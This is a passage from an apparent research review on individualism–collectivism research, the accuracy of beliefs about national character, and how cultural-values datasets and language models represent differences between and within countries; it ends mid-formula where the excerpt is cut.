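The size of a country's gap in individualism was almost unrelated to the size of its gap in collectivism, with a rank correlation of 0.10 across 46 countries. This is further evidence against putting the two on a single scale, as Hofstede did.

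### What counts as collectivism

Oyserman and colleagues found 27 different questionnaires, and most of the collectivism scales among them asked about duty to one's group, such as whether you would help a relative in financial difficulty. About two thirds also asked about seeking advice, with statements such as "Before making a decision, I always consult with others." A woman who asks a model what to do about her sick father would score as more collectivist on such an item, wherever she comes from.

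The choice of questions could change the size of a difference between countries or even reverse it. Americans were 0.49 standard deviations more individualist than the Japanese in studies that asked about being unique, but 0.66 less individualist in studies that didn't. People in Hong Kong were 0.34 more collectivist than Americans when the scale didn't ask about belonging to groups, but 0.41 less collectivist when it did. The gap between mainland China and the United States was 0.98 when the questions covered group harmony and 0.23 when they didn't. Some of these comparisons rest on only three or four studies, and the questionnaires also differed in other ways, so the exact numbers are unreliable.

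Oyserman and colleagues conclude that researchers should define collectivism more narrowly, as duty to the group and, in international comparisons, concern for harmony. Americans enjoy belonging to groups and often ask others for advice, so including questions about belonging and advice hides any difference in duty between Americans and people in other countries.

In their review of research on relationships, they also report that Americans often feel as obligated to their families as other people do, but see the obligation as voluntary. If that is right, an American daughter may do as much for her father as a Chinese daughter but explain it differently. However, they contradict this in the paper's discussion, where they write that Americans feel close to their families but not obligated to them.

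Over 80 per cent of the studies used undergraduates, and results for the same country varied widely. For individualism in Japan, about 97 per cent of the variation among the 15 results reflected differences between the studies rather than chance. The average of 0.25 therefore combines very different findings, and a new study could easily get a result far from it.

### Is the contrast wrong, or only the questionnaires?

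*Psychological Bulletin* published the meta-analysis with four comments, including Bond's on levels of analysis and Fiske's (2002) *Using Individualism and Collectivism to Compare Cultures*. Fiske argued that if small changes in scales or samples produce very different results, the concepts themselves may not be valid. He also criticized researchers for treating nations as cultures, lumping together all kinds of social relationships, and assuming that people everywhere understand a rating scale in the same way. A narrower scale would answer only some of these objections, because a questionnaire about duty alone could still treat a daughter's duty to her father and an employee's duty to a boss as the same thing.

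Shinobu Kitayama criticised the reliance on attitude questionnaires because he sees culture as a system of practices and everyday situations, much of which people can't report as an opinion. For example, someone may defer to older colleagues all day without having thought about whether deference is good. J. G. Miller called for going "beyond individualism and collectivism" in the subtitle of a 2002 comment, *Bringing culture to basic psychological theory*.

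Oyserman, Kemmelmeier and Coon (2002), in *Cultural Psychology, A New Look*, replied that the concern was warranted but the contrast still helps organise research on culture and the mind. In their model, a society's history and institutions shape everyday situations, and people respond to those situations as they understand them. Individualist and collectivist strategies are each useful in some situations, so human minds have probably adapted to think in both ways.

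This is a reasonable defence of the concepts, but it makes them much less useful to a dataset builder. If everyone can think in both ways, a person's country indicates at most which way of thinking is more common there. A model would also need information about the person's situation.

### Comparing oneself with the neighbours

Kitayama's objection leaves open the possibility that Japanese people are more collectivist than Americans but questionnaires fail to detect it. The best-known reason this might happen is the reference-group effect, in which people tend to judge themselves against those around them. Asked how devoted they are to their families, a typical person may answer "about average" both in a country where everyone is devoted and in one where devotion is rare.

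We can write the effect as

$$\text{reported gap} = (1-\lambda) \times \text{true gap}$$

where $\lambda$ is how far people adjust their answers to the average of their compatriots. At $\lambda = 0$ they don't adjust at all, and at $\lambda = 1$ the two countries report the same average, however much they differ. Differences within each country remain visible, because compatriots share a standard of comparison.

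The Association for Psychological Science's *Why Your Understanding of Collectivism Is Probably Wrong* says that Heine, Lehman and colleagues produced good evidence in 2002 that people's questionnaire answers depend on whom they compare themselves with. Experts on both cultures considered East Asians more collectivist than North Americans, but ordinary questionnaires didn't show this. When the researchers told people which group to compare themselves with, the expected differences became larger.

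Stereotypes could also explain that experiment's result. A Japanese student asked to compare herself with North Americans has to rely on what she believes about them. If she believes they are individualists, she will rate herself as more collectivist, whether or not her belief is true. The experts' opinions could reflect a shared stereotype too.

The effect can't easily explain Oyserman and colleagues' whole pattern either. With $\lambda$ at 0.75, the reported gap of 0.25 in individualism between Japan and the United States would mean a true gap of 1.0. But the same adjustment would turn mainland China's gap with the United States from 0.46 into 1.84, so the two countries' distributions would overlap by only 36 per cent. Avoiding this would require assuming that the Japanese adjust their answers more than the Chinese do. For collectivism, where Americans scored slightly higher than the Japanese,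 only a $\lambda$ above 1 would reverse the result.

The effect also predicts larger gaps between ethnic groups in one country than between countries, because groups in the same country share more of a common standard. Oyserman and colleagues found mostly smaller gaps within the United States, though this may also be because Asian Americans have become more like their neighbours.

Some people also tend to agree with questionnaire statements regardless of their content. *Individualism and collectivism* (Oyserman and Uskul, 2008) cites evidence that this is less common in more individualist countries. If Chinese respondents agree more readily, their scores rise on both scales, which makes the gap in individualism look too small and the gap in collectivism too large. Reversing the sign of the collectivism gap and then averaging the two gaps cancels the bias if it is the same on both scales.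 The average is 0.56 for mainland China and 0.10 for Japan, so the difference between the two countries remains.

A null result from self-ratings is therefore weaker evidence of similarity than it looks, but it still gives a developer no reason to assume a difference.

### Japan and the United States

Japan matters because researchers have often used it to represent the collectivist East. In *An Unsupported Common View*, Takano and Osaka reviewed 15 studies comparing Japan and the United States, and 14 did not support the view that the Japanese are more collectivist. They judged the remaining study to bear little relation to the usual meaning of individualism and collectivism. They suggest that observers saw the Japanese act collectively in the past and attributed this to national character rather than circumstances.

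Counting studies doesn't measure the size of a difference, and a small study can easily miss a real one. But the pooled results of Oyserman and colleagues also show no greater collectivism in Japan. Oyserman and Uskul describe Japan, and to some extent Korea, as exceptions to the pattern. They report that some researchers blame the questionnaires, while others think students there no longer hold traditional values.

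In a second review, mainly covering the following two decades, Takano and Osaka (2018) again found that most studies did not support the common view. They say that all four published commentaries agreed that the view is untenable. This understates the disagreement, since Hamamura and Takemura (2018), in *Common view by whom?*, called the review's conclusion "misguided" and criticised its method.

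Much of the dispute is about what counts as evidence. Differences between countries are mostly small when individuals report on themselves, but a clearer pattern appears when whole countries are ranked. Five country-level measures of individualism or related values, including Hofstede's, GLOBE's and Schwartz's, correlate at 0.70 to 0.92 across 37 countries, according to the online supplement to *Individualism-Collectivism*, a study that reconstructs Hofstede's dimension. The ranking of countries therefore doesn't depend on one questionnaire.

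Correlations show whether measures put countries in a similar order, but not how far apart the countries are. Halving every gap on one measure would leave the correlations unchanged. The University of Sussex's *New Global Study debunks East vs West Cultural Stereotypes* reports that Hofstede's scores made English-speaking Western countries look 27 points too individualist and East Asian countries 22 points too collectivist. Together, these errors add 49 points to the gap between the two regions, on a scale of about 100. Hofstede scored the United States at 91 and China at 20. If the average errors applied to these two countries, the gap would shrink from 71 points to 22.

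### More than two kinds of self

*The “common view” and the “cultural binary”* (Vignoles, 2018), a commentary on the Japanese reviews, argues that the common view of the two nations is the best-known example of a broader habit of dividing the world in two.

In 1991, Markus and Kitayama proposed an influential version of this division, which contrasts an independent Western self with an interdependent Eastern one. Vignoles and colleagues tested it in *Beyond the "East–West" Dichotomy* (2016). They developed a questionnaire with 2,924 students in 16 nations, then gave it to 7,279 adults from 55 cultural groups in 33 nations.

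Independence and interdependence varied along seven dimensions instead of one. People differed in how unique they saw themselves as being, and how separate from the people close to them. They also differed in whether they made decisions alone, relied on themselves, behaved consistently in different settings, expressed disagreement, and put their own interests first. Each cultural group was independent on some dimensions and interdependent on others, and the combinations varied with individualism, economic development and religious heritage.

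The woman with the job offer could feel deeply connected to her father and still insist on making the decision herself. A dataset with a single label for an "interdependent self" can't represent this, because the label implies that someone who feels connected will also defer. Scores on the seven dimensions still come from people's descriptions of themselves, so the reference-group effect could hide some of the differences between countries.

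### Can a prompt make someone more collectivist?

If everyone has both outlooks, a small cue should be able to bring out either one. Oyserman (2008), in *High Power, Low Power, and Equality*, describes this approach as a third wave of research, which assumes that both outlooks are available everywhere but that societies differ in how often situations bring them out.

Psychologists test this by priming, which means giving people a task that brings an idea to mind before measuring something apparently unrelated. One group circles words such as "I" and "me" in a short text, while another circles "we" and "us". In another version, one group describes how they differ from their family and friends, while another describes what they have in common with them. Because the researchers assign the tasks at random, any difference between the groups must come from the task or from chance. Comparisons between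 countries can't isolate a cause this way, since countries also differ in wealth, law and much else.

Oyserman and Lee (2008), in *Does Culture Influence What and How We Think?*, pooled these experiments. Priming had moderate effects on how people related to others and processed information, but only small effects on their values and descriptions of themselves. The effects were similar in direction and size to the differences between countries. They conclude that national differences may arise from how often everyday life brings each outlook to mind.

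The experiments may not test collectivism in the sense that matters here. Oyserman and colleagues pointed out in 2002 that most primes make people think about closeness or similarity rather than duty, and that Americans can feel very close to others without being collectivist.

Failed replications are another reason for caution about priming studies. In 2014, Klein and colleagues' Many Labs project tried to replicate 13 psychological effects with 6,344 people in 36 samples. Ten replicated consistently, but the two that used subtle primes did not. One was the supposed effect of seeing an American flag on how conservative people are, in which the flag made them more conservative, and the other was that a picture of money makes people more supportive of the existing social system. Neither tested individualism, so the results don't refute Oyserman and Lee's conclusion. But they suggest that published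 studies can overstate how much brief cues change people's values, and the effects on values were already small in the priming meta-analysis.

### Where countries differ more

Saucier and colleagues (2015), in *Cross-Cultural Differences in a Global "Survey of World Views"*, asked which differences between countries are largest, without assuming that individualism was the most important. They surveyed 8,883 people, nearly all of them students, in 33 countries that together have more than two thirds of the world's population, using questions from measures of nearly 50 psychological variables. The largest differences concerned religion, everyday norms of conduct, family roles and living arrangements, and ethnic nationalism. Values, which cross-cultural psychologists study most, differed less.

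To compare such topics with collectivism, we need a common measure. For a yes-or-no question, the between-country share for two countries of equal weight (the fixation index) is

$$F_{ST} = \frac{(p_1-p_2)^2}{4\,\bar{p}\,(1-\bar{p})}$$

where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the proportions answering yes and $\bar{p}$ is their average.

The Pew Research Center's *The Global Divide on Homosexuality Persists* (2020) reports the share of people in each of 34 countries who think that society should accept homosexuality. In the United States, 72 per cent did. The table compares these results with the gaps that Oyserman and colleagues found in collectivism, which has been regarded as the main cultural divide for four decades.

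| Country compared with the United States | Accept homosexuality (%) | Between-country share: homosexuality (%) | Between-country share: collectivism (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | 68 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Mexico | 69 | 0.1 | 7 |
| South Korea | 44 | 8 | 0.1 |
| India | 37 | 12 | 7 |
| Nigeria | 7 | 44 | 19 |

Americans and Nigerians differ much more in their attitudes to homosexuality than in collectivism, but Americans differ little from the Japanese or Mexicans in these attitudes, so the differences don't follow an East–West line. The comparison is rough, because Pew surveyed adults in 2019 and the collectivism studies mostly surveyed students before 2000. Reducing opinions to yes or no also tends to make differences between countries look smaller, so those over homosexuality may be larger than they appear.

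Countries can differ even more on religion. In the seventh wave of the World Values Survey, more than nine in ten Indonesians said that religion was very important in their lives, compared with fewer than one in twenty Chinese. Even if the figures were only 90 and 5 per cent, about 72 per cent of the variation in answers would lie between the two countries. A little under four in ten Americans gave that answer, so the share between the United States and China is smaller, at a little under 20 per cent, but still about twice the share for collectivism. However, the usual Chinese word for religion suggests organised religion, so someone who regularly makes offerings to ancestors may say that religion is unimportant.

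In the same survey, people nearly everywhere say that family is very important to them. They disagree much more about who should do what in a family and at work. In recent waves, about eight in ten or more Egyptians agreed that men should have more right to a job than women when jobs are scarce, but only a few per cent of Swedes did. Egypt and Sweden are near opposite ends of the ranking, and more than half of the variation lies between them. Local expectations of daughters and sons might therefore be more useful than a general collectivism score to a model advising the woman about her father.

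Differences in attitudes to authority are harder to interpret. In Steel and Taras's pooled data, Hofstede's power distance varied more between countries than individualism did. But in the World Values Survey, more than half of Americans say greater respect for authority would be a good thing, while fewer than one in twenty Japanese do. The difference between the two countries accounts for at least a quarter of the variation in their answers, and it runs opposite to the stereotype of deferential Asians. The wording may partly explain this, since the Japanese version mentions power as well as authority.

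### Nationality, wealth and generation

Some of these contrasts may be due to wealth or education. Student samples help separate education from nationality, because everyone in them has reached university. Saucier and colleagues still found large differences over religion and family roles among students, so unequal schooling can't be the whole explanation. Oyserman and colleagues found that the gap in collectivism between Chinese and American respondents was 0.74 among students and 0.52 among adults, who were mostly business managers. Higher education had evidently not made Chinese students answer like American ones.

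Taiwan offers a rough test of whether national wealth explains the gaps with the United States. It was much richer than mainland China throughout the period of the studies, yet its gaps were larger on both scales, so wealth alone can't explain them. In the pooled studies by Taras and colleagues, however, the poorest people were the most collectivist, so wealth may matter more for differences within a country than for this comparison.

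Acceptance of homosexuality generally rises with national wealth, but there are exceptions. In the Pew survey, 54 per cent of South Africans accepted it, compared with 44 per cent of South Koreans, who are much richer on average. Within South Korea, 79 per cent of people under 30 accepted it, compared with 23 per cent of those aged 50 and over. This gap of 56 percentage points was twice the gap between South Korea and the United States. A default based on the South Korean majority would therefore probably be wrong for a young woman in Seoul.

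*Worldwide divergence of values* (Jackson and Medvedev, 2024) uses the World Values Survey to track values in 76 countries from 1981 to 2022. Values related to tolerance and self-expression diverged most, especially between rich Western countries and the rest of the world. Countries with similar incomes tended to have similar values throughout the period. But geographic closeness became a stronger predictor of similar values over time, as neighbouring countries grew more alike while the world as a whole diverged. Growing richer has therefore not made countries converge on Western values, and data from the 1980s would understate some of today's differences.

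In the table below, percentages are the share of variation that lies between the two countries or groups.

| Contrast | Evidence | Size | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Americans are more individualist than mainland Chinese | Four studies pooled by Oyserman and colleagues | 5% | Mostly students, before 2000 |
| Mainland Chinese are more collectivist than Americans | Nine studies in the same meta-analysis | 10% | Much smaller without questions on harmony |
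| Japanese are more collectivist than Americans | 17 studies in the same meta-analysis; reviews by Takano and Osaka | 0.1%, in the opposite direction | Reference-group effect |
| US minorities are more collectivist than white Americans | 20 to 31 comparisons per group in the same meta-analysis | 0% to 4% | Almost entirely students |
| Western selves are independent and Eastern selves interdependent | Vignoles and colleagues, 33 nations | No single size, because the contrast splits into seven dimensions | Self-ratings |
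| Religion matters more in some countries | World Values Survey; Saucier and colleagues | US–China just under 20%; Indonesia–China over 70% | Meaning of "religion" in Chinese |
| Sexual morality differs | Pew Research Center | US–Japan 0.2%; US–Nigeria 44% | Large differences between generations |
| Family and gender roles differ | World Values Survey; Saucier and colleagues | Sweden–Egypt over 50% | The two countries are near the extremes |
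| Respect for authority differs | World Values Survey | US–Japan at least 25%, with Americans wanting more of it | Japanese wording |

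## Do people know what their own country values?

Most of the evidence on these contrasts comes from people describing themselves. Alignment data often records typicality judgements instead, which are raters' opinions of what is usual in a country rather than their own views. PLURAL asked its human evaluators for a judgement of this kind, and Yao and colleagues asked their simulated citizens for one. A Chinese rater may think that the woman with the sick father should take the job, and still mark "a daughter has to stay" as the more Chinese answer.

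People can agree on what is typical in their country and still be wrong. Yet dataset makers tend to treat an answer as accurate when raters agree on it.

### The typical compatriot

One large test of this concerns personality. Terracciano, Abdel-Khalek and colleagues (2005), in *National Character Does Not Reflect Mean Personality Trait Levels in 49 Cultures*, had 3,989 people, mostly students, describe the typical member of their own culture on 30 scales, such as anxious to calm. The researchers compared the average descriptions with personality self-ratings from 25,732 people in 30 cultures, and with ratings that people in 47 cultures had given of 11,479 individuals they knew.

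If the descriptions were accurate, cultures that call their typical member orderly would have more orderly people. The median correlation between the descriptions and people's scores was 0.04, which is almost zero. Only in Poland did the description of the typical member match both sets of scores better than chance.

People also greatly overestimated the differences between countries. German-speaking Swiss rated their typical compatriot 2.8 standard deviations more conscientious than Indonesians rated theirs. When people rated individuals they knew, the largest gap between any two cultures was 0.8. This comparison is rough because the two sets of ratings used different questionnaires. However, *The Inaccuracy of National Character Stereotypes* (McCrae, Chan et al., 2013) cites a study of six samples from around the Baltic in which people described themselves and their typical compatriot using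 the same questions. National differences were six times larger in the descriptions of the typical compatriot.

Two raters from the same culture agreed only weakly, with a median correlation of 0.17. Yet the average of about 81 raters had a reliability of 0.94, so a second panel of that size would have produced nearly the same average. Both figures fit the standard formula for pooling $k$ raters who correlate at $r$:

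$$R_k = \frac{k\,r}{1+(k-1)\,r}$$

With $r$ at 0.17 and $k$ at 81, $R_k$ is 0.94. A larger panel raises $R_k$ whether or not the raters are right, because averaging removes individual quirks and keeps whatever the raters have in common, including a shared mistake. For example, northern and southern Italians agree that southerners are warm and northerners cold and organised, but ratings of real individuals show no difference between the two groups, according to *Conceptual and methodological issues in the study of the personality-and-culture relationship*.

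People are much better at judging personality differences between ages and sexes than between nations. McCrae and colleagues repeated the test with 3,323 raters in 26 cultures, who described a typical man or woman of a particular age. The match between beliefs and assessed personality was 0.12 for national differences, compared with 0.74 for age differences and 0.67 for sex differences. One likely reason is that nearly everyone knows many men and women, young and old, but few people know enough foreigners to tell how their compatriots differ.

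These results show that a large panel of native raters can reach a stable but wrong answer. But they are all about personality traits such as anxiety and orderliness, so they don't show that people misjudge their compatriots' values.

### Are the self-descriptions at fault?

The test assumes that average self-descriptions and acquaintances' ratings are valid measures. Heine, Buchtel and Norenzayan (2008), in *What Do Cross-National Comparisons of Personality Traits Tell Us?*, reject that assumption because of the reference-group effect. They used outside indicators of conscientiousness, such as the speed of postal workers, the accuracy of bank clocks, and a country's wealth and life expectancy. These indicators correlated strongly with beliefs about national character, but not with self-descriptions or acquaintances' ratings. On this reading, people judge their compatriots accurately and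 the questionnaire averages are misleading.

McCrae and colleagues reply that the reference-group effect would shrink the gaps between countries but leave their order much the same, and the test depends on the order. They also point to Canada and the United States, whose assessed personality profiles are similar (a correlation of 0.66) but whose stereotypes of their own typical citizen tend to be opposite (−0.53). If Canadians and Americans judge themselves by the same standards, their similar scores mean they really are similar, and at least one of the stereotypes is wrong.

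The outside indicators have problems too. Raters know which countries are rich, and may assume that rich countries have hard-working people. This would produce a correlation between wealth and ratings of national character even if the assumption were false. Across the 50 American states, where people presumably share a standard of comparison, average conscientiousness had a correlation of −0.19 with wealth. *An Attempt to Validate National Mean Scores of Conscientiousness* (Mõttus, Allik and Realo, 2010) adds that the accuracy of bank clocks depends on only a handful of people, and that an indicator that works for individuals may not work for countries. For instance, unhappy individuals are more likely to kill themselves, but happier countries have higher suicide rates.

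Heine and colleagues give good reason to distrust averages of self-descriptions, especially for conscientiousness. But even if these averages are unreliable, that doesn't show the raters are right, because their beliefs may come from what they know about a country's economy and institutions rather than from knowing its people.

This matters for value research because GLOBE's "as is" scores are also judgements of what is typical. Across 33 cultures, GLOBE's scale for how far ahead people plan correlated at 0.65 with the stereotype of conscientiousness, and its scale for generosity and friendliness correlated at 0.50 with the stereotype of agreeableness. A developer who uses these scores may therefore be partly teaching a model what managers believe about their country.

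### Values people hold and values they expect of others

In *Perceived Cultural Importance and Actual Self-Importance of Values in Cultural Identification* (2007), Wan, Chiu and colleagues gave 66 white American students and 65 Hong Kong students a list of nine individualist and nine collectivist values. Each student chose the ten that mattered most to them, then estimated what percentage of people in each culture would choose each value.

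The students' own choices matched the usual contrast on ten of the 18 values. Two values showed the reverse, as more Americans chose striving for the common good and more Hong Kong students chose autonomy. The other six showed no reliable difference. The American students expected a much neater division, with eight individualist values more popular among Americans and eight collectivist ones more popular in Hong Kong.

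The Hong Kong students, by contrast, expected 16 of the 18 values to be more popular among Americans, including most of the collectivist ones. These estimates can hardly all be right, because everyone had to choose exactly ten values. The true percentages therefore add up to 1,000 in each group, and neither group can be well ahead on nearly everything. A dataset maker who asked both groups what is typically Chinese would get two incompatible answers, one of which closely follows the textbook contrast.

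In a second study, 100 students in an American psychology class rated Schwartz's 56 values for themselves and for an average student at their university. Across the values, the two sets of ratings correlated at 0.68. Family security was among the students' own top ten values but not among the top ten they attributed to the average student. Pleasure and ambition were in the top ten only for the average student. Nearly four fifths of the class were women, so their values may actually have differed somewhat from the average student's.

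Wan and colleagues' correlation of 0.68 can't be compared directly with Terracciano and colleagues' 0.04 because the studies measured different things. Wan and colleagues tested whether students know which values are popular at their university. Since people in most societies rank values in a similar order, a student could do well by knowing what people everywhere care about. Terracciano and colleagues tested whether people know how their own culture differs from others, which is what raters need to know when they help create cultural data.

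### Saudi men and their neighbours

The clearest evidence that people can misjudge their compatriots' views comes from Saudi Arabia, where by custom husbands usually have the final say on whether their wives work. Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott (2020), in *Misperceived Social Norms*, found that the vast majority of young married men privately supported women working outside the home. The men greatly underestimated how many other men like them did so, even though they were rewarded for accuracy. They made the same mistake even when the other men were their neighbours.

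Bursztyn and colleagues then told some of the men, chosen at random, the true level of support. These men were more likely to sign their wives up for a job-matching service, and months later their wives were more likely to have applied and interviewed for a job outside the home.

A follow-up, *Perceptions of Norms about Working Mothers*, asked male and female students at King Saud University in Riyadh six questions. These students also mostly underestimated support for women working, but the pattern was markedly different on three questions about how a mother's job affects her family. People may therefore misjudge one norm but not a closely related one, so a dataset maker can't correct all typicality judgements by the same amount.

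*How Are Gender Norms Perceived?* (Bursztyn, Cappelen and colleagues, 2023) used nationally representative surveys from 60 countries and found that people misjudge gender norms throughout the world, not only in Saudi Arabia. In less gender-equal countries, people underestimated support for both women's basic rights and affirmative action, particularly men's support. In more equal countries, they still underestimated support for basic rights but overestimated support for affirmative action, particularly women's.

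In a later version, Bursztyn and colleagues attribute the global pattern mainly to people stereotyping men's and women's opinions and giving too much weight to the minority view. For example, if 85 per cent of a country supports something, people might guess 70. Pooling more raters wouldn't correct this, because most err in the same direction.

### Shared beliefs as part of culture

Some psychologists think people's beliefs about what their country values belong in any account of its culture, whether or not they are accurate. Chiu, Gelfand and colleagues (2010), in *Intersubjective Culture*, argue that people often act on the values they think are widespread rather than on their own. They cite surveys in which most Japanese people wanted to be independent but expected other Japanese to put interdependence first. Poles and Americans held individualist and collectivist values to the same extent,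 but Poles expected their compatriots to be collectivists and Americans expected theirs to be individualists.

These expectations can explain behaviour that people's own values don't. In one study that Chiu and colleagues review, collectivism explained why people in some cultures pay less attention to intentions when they assign blame, but only when researchers measured it as a belief about others. In other studies, the values people attributed to their compatriots predicted conformity and traditional behaviour, while their own values predicted helping others and making independent choices.

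Chiu and colleagues also explain how a belief can survive when few people privately agree with it. In a village of rice growers who share an irrigation channel, a farmer who boasts about a good harvest risks losing access to water. So everyone acts modestly and sees their neighbours do the same, which seems to confirm that the villagers value modesty. No farmer gains by being the first to behave differently, even if most would prefer to.

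On this view, Heine and colleagues' indicators correlate with beliefs about national character because those beliefs guide behaviour. Chiu and colleagues argue that the beliefs can't be mere stereotypes, since they tend to match a country's institutions. But people may infer their compatriots' values from those institutions, just as they may infer a nation's diligence from its wealth. For example, a Saudi man who judged his neighbours' views by the custom of guardianship would have underestimated their support for women working.

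The Saudi experiment supports both sides, because the men's belief was false but correcting it changed their behaviour. A typicality judgement therefore measures what people expect of each other. Those expectations are relevant if the woman wants to know whether her relatives will reproach her for leaving, although her relatives may be more understanding than everyone assumes. The judgement is poor evidence of what they privately think, and it contains no information about what she wants.

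A developer who labels typicality judgements as a country's values can also help a mistaken belief persist. If a Saudi husband asked a model trained on those labels whether other men would disapprove of his wife taking a job, the answer would probably be yes. Bursztyn and colleagues got men to help their wives look for work by telling them that other men would not disapprove.

### Inferring a shared answer from agreement

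Anthropologists have a more careful way to use agreement. Cultural consensus theory, which Yao and colleagues cite for their panel of simulated raters, starts from a set of questions for which the researcher has no answer key. If a group shares one key, people agree with each other only to the extent that each of them knows it. The agreement between persons $i$ and $j$ should then be

$$r_{ij} = c_i\,c_j$$

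where $c$ is a person's cultural competence, or how closely their answers follow the shared key. Two people with competences of 0.8 and 0.5 should correlate at 0.4. The researcher works backwards from the correlations to each person's competence, then estimates the key by averaging everyone's answers, with more weight for more competent people.

The pattern of correlations also indicates whether there is a single answer key. If every pair among four people correlates at 0.6, a single factor, meaning one underlying pattern of answers, accounts for 70 per cent of the variation, and the next largest accounts for 10 per cent. If the four are instead split into two pairs, with a correlation of 0.6 within each pair and −0.2 between them, the first factor accounts for only 50 per cent and the second for 30 per cent. Researchers usually want the first factor to be at least three times as large as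 the second before they speak of a consensus, so the divided group does not meet that standard.

Cultural consensus theory improves on counting votes because it can reveal that a country has two sets of answers, but it can't establish that a shared answer is true. If every Saudi man underestimates his neighbours' support for working women, the theory would treat their shared mistake as cultural knowledge. The theory also assumes that informants agree only because of a shared answer key. Simulated raters violate this assumption because one model produces them all.

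Pothugunta and Lalor applied the theory to language models in *Carefully Considering Culture* (August 2026). They had ten models answer World Values Survey questions on 12 topics as people from ten countries, using six prompts per model. They then compared the 60 sets of answers for each country with those of real respondents. Five of the countries, including Japan and Germany, are ethnically uniform, and the other five, including Mexico and the United States, are ethnically mixed.

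The researchers measured how often the models' consensus answer matched the human one. They also calculated the share of variation the first factor explained among models, minus the share it explained among people. A positive difference means the models agreed with each other more than people did. Each cell gives the result for mixed countries first and uniform ones second.

| Topic | Matching answers (%) | Models' extra agreement (percentage points) |
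|---|---|---|
| Corruption | 80 / 88 | +22.8 / +12.1 |
| Religion | 100 / 80 | +16.7 / +17.6 |
| Social values and norms | 61 / 63 | +4.2 / +6.5 |
| Science and technology | 36 / 48 | +20.2 / +15.0 |
| Economic values | 28 / 32 | +13.9 / +8.2 |
| Happiness and well-being | 44 / 36 | −3.1 / −30.5 |

Pothugunta and Lalor call the result for corruption and religion "consensus inflation", because the models mostly gave the right answer but with too little disagreement. They call the result for science and economics a "heterogeneity gap", because the models agreed with each other more than people did but usually missed the human consensus. They call the result for happiness in the uniform countries a "consensus gap", because people shared a pattern of answers that the models did not form. The models agreed with each other more than people did in 18 of the 24 combinations of topic and type of country.

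Science and technology shows the risk of relying on simulated raters. The models' answers on this topic agree strongly, but a dataset maker who used only these answers would be wrong more than half the time.

The exact figures are somewhat uncertain. Five of the ten models belong to one family, Alibaba's Qwen, and each model answered six times, so some of their agreement is repetition. A sample of 60 also tends to produce a larger first factor by chance than a national sample of a thousand or more, which could explain the smaller positive differences.

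Pothugunta and Lalor's scoring is also flawed because they drop the minus sign when they calculate competence. In the example with two camps, all four people would look fully competent, and the "consensus" would be the plain average of two opposing views. Their method can therefore hide the kind of division that the theory is good at finding, although this matters little on topics where nearly everyone leans the same way.

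### Judging one's own country

Borah, Augenstein and Mihalcea (2026), in *Whose Norms?*, found that raters agreed with one another less about their own country than about others. If native raters shared one set of answers, they should agree most about their own country. The study gave 200 people in Brazil, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States short scenarios in which a local custom conflicts with a personal preference, such as whether to wait for the host to begin a meal or eat while the food is hot. Participants said what they would do themselves and what would be socially appropriate. Some scenarios were set in their own country and others in countries nearby or far away.

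Borah and colleagues found that participants agreed least when judging scenarios from their own country, with agreement measured as the share who chose the more popular option. The researchers suggest that people see more variety in groups they belong to and judge unfamiliar cultures by simpler rules. This fits the weak agreement among Terracciano and colleagues' raters, who were also describing their own cultures.

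Politeness may also explain the result. Someone who imagines being a guest abroad may follow the local custom to be safe, but feel freer at home. The measure also depends on group size, because among three people choosing between two options, at least two always agree. The study had 63 scenarios and further divided the answers by demographic group, so some groups were probably small. Still, the result is a reason to be cautious about using agreement to pick the best raters, since outsiders with a simple picture of a country may agree with each other more than its residents do.

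People's own choices differed modestly overall from what they considered appropriate, and the direction of the difference varied by country. Brazilians and Indians allowed themselves more freedom than they thought society would. Americans and South Africans chose the custom for themselves more often than they judged it the appropriate option. Dataset makers therefore can't assume that people are always more relaxed about customs than they think others are.

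Borah and colleagues also gave the scenarios to six models, most of them small. GPT-5.4-mini was the best at picking the option that most people chose. But the correlation between how much its answers varied and how much people disagreed was only 0.24, and the other models' correlations were lower. Asking a model to answer as a person of a given nationality, age and sex didn't reliably help. It brought two models' answers closer to the proportion of people who chose each option, but moved DeepSeek's further away. A dataset maker who replaced native raters with models like these would learn little about which questions divide a country.

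## What happens to cultural differences in trained models?

A model that served users in both Chengdu and Chicago well would preserve the differences between Chinese and American people and the disagreements within each country. Training can reduce either kind of variation. Flattening means that the model's answers differ less between countries than people's answers do. Homogenisation means that the model's answers for a group vary less than the answers of the group's members. Some studies combine the two in a single score, which makes their results look more contradictory than they are.

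This invented example shows how the two errors combine. Four people in each of two countries rate, from 1 to 5, how strongly they agree that adult children should live near an ailing parent. The gap is the difference between the country means, and the spread is the standard deviation within each country.

| | Country A | Country B | Gap | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 5, 4, 4, 3 | 4, 3, 3, 2 | 1 | 0.71 |
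| Model that flattens | 5, 4, 4, 3 | 5, 4, 4, 3 | 0 | 0.71 |
| Model that homogenises | 4, 4, 4, 4 | 3, 3, 3, 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Model that does both | 4, 4, 4, 3 | 4, 3, 3, 3 | 0.5 | 0.43 |
| Model that homogenises and exaggerates | 5, 5, 5, 5 | 2, 2, 2, 2 | 3 | 0 |

The homogenising model gets both countries' averages right but predicts that everyone within a country agrees. The flattening model produces a realistic range of opinions but no difference between the countries. If a model halved both the gap between the countries' averages and the spread of opinion within each country, the between-country share of variation would stay the same as among people, so a researcher who checked only that share would miss both errors.

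### Everyday norms in 90 societies

The clearest test of flattening alone is *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling, 2026). The study used a survey in which 25,422 people, mostly students, rated how appropriate 15 behaviours are in ten situations. GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro then estimated each society's average rating for all 150 combinations. Because the models estimated averages, disagreement within a society couldn't affect the comparison.

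The differences between societies in the models' estimates were 43 to 49 per cent as large as those measured in the survey. Correcting for chance differences between the survey's samples raised the figures only to between 47 and 54 per cent. Within each society, the models spread their ratings of the different scenarios more widely than people did, so the smaller differences between societies don't simply result from the models avoiding extreme numbers.

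The models were also poor at telling which societies are stricter. For an average scenario, their estimates correlated with the survey averages at only 0.23 to 0.33. They did much better on kissing and flirting than on talking or reading a newspaper, perhaps because people write more about differences in what they find vulgar. Asking in the local language removed 22 to 69 per cent of the shortfall, depending on the model, but in two of the four models the added differences did not match the real ones any better.

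A developer might be tempted to fix flattening by stretching a model's differences to their proper size. The following formula gives the squared error of the estimates, relative to assuming that all societies have the same norms:

$$E = 1 + k^2 - 2rk$$

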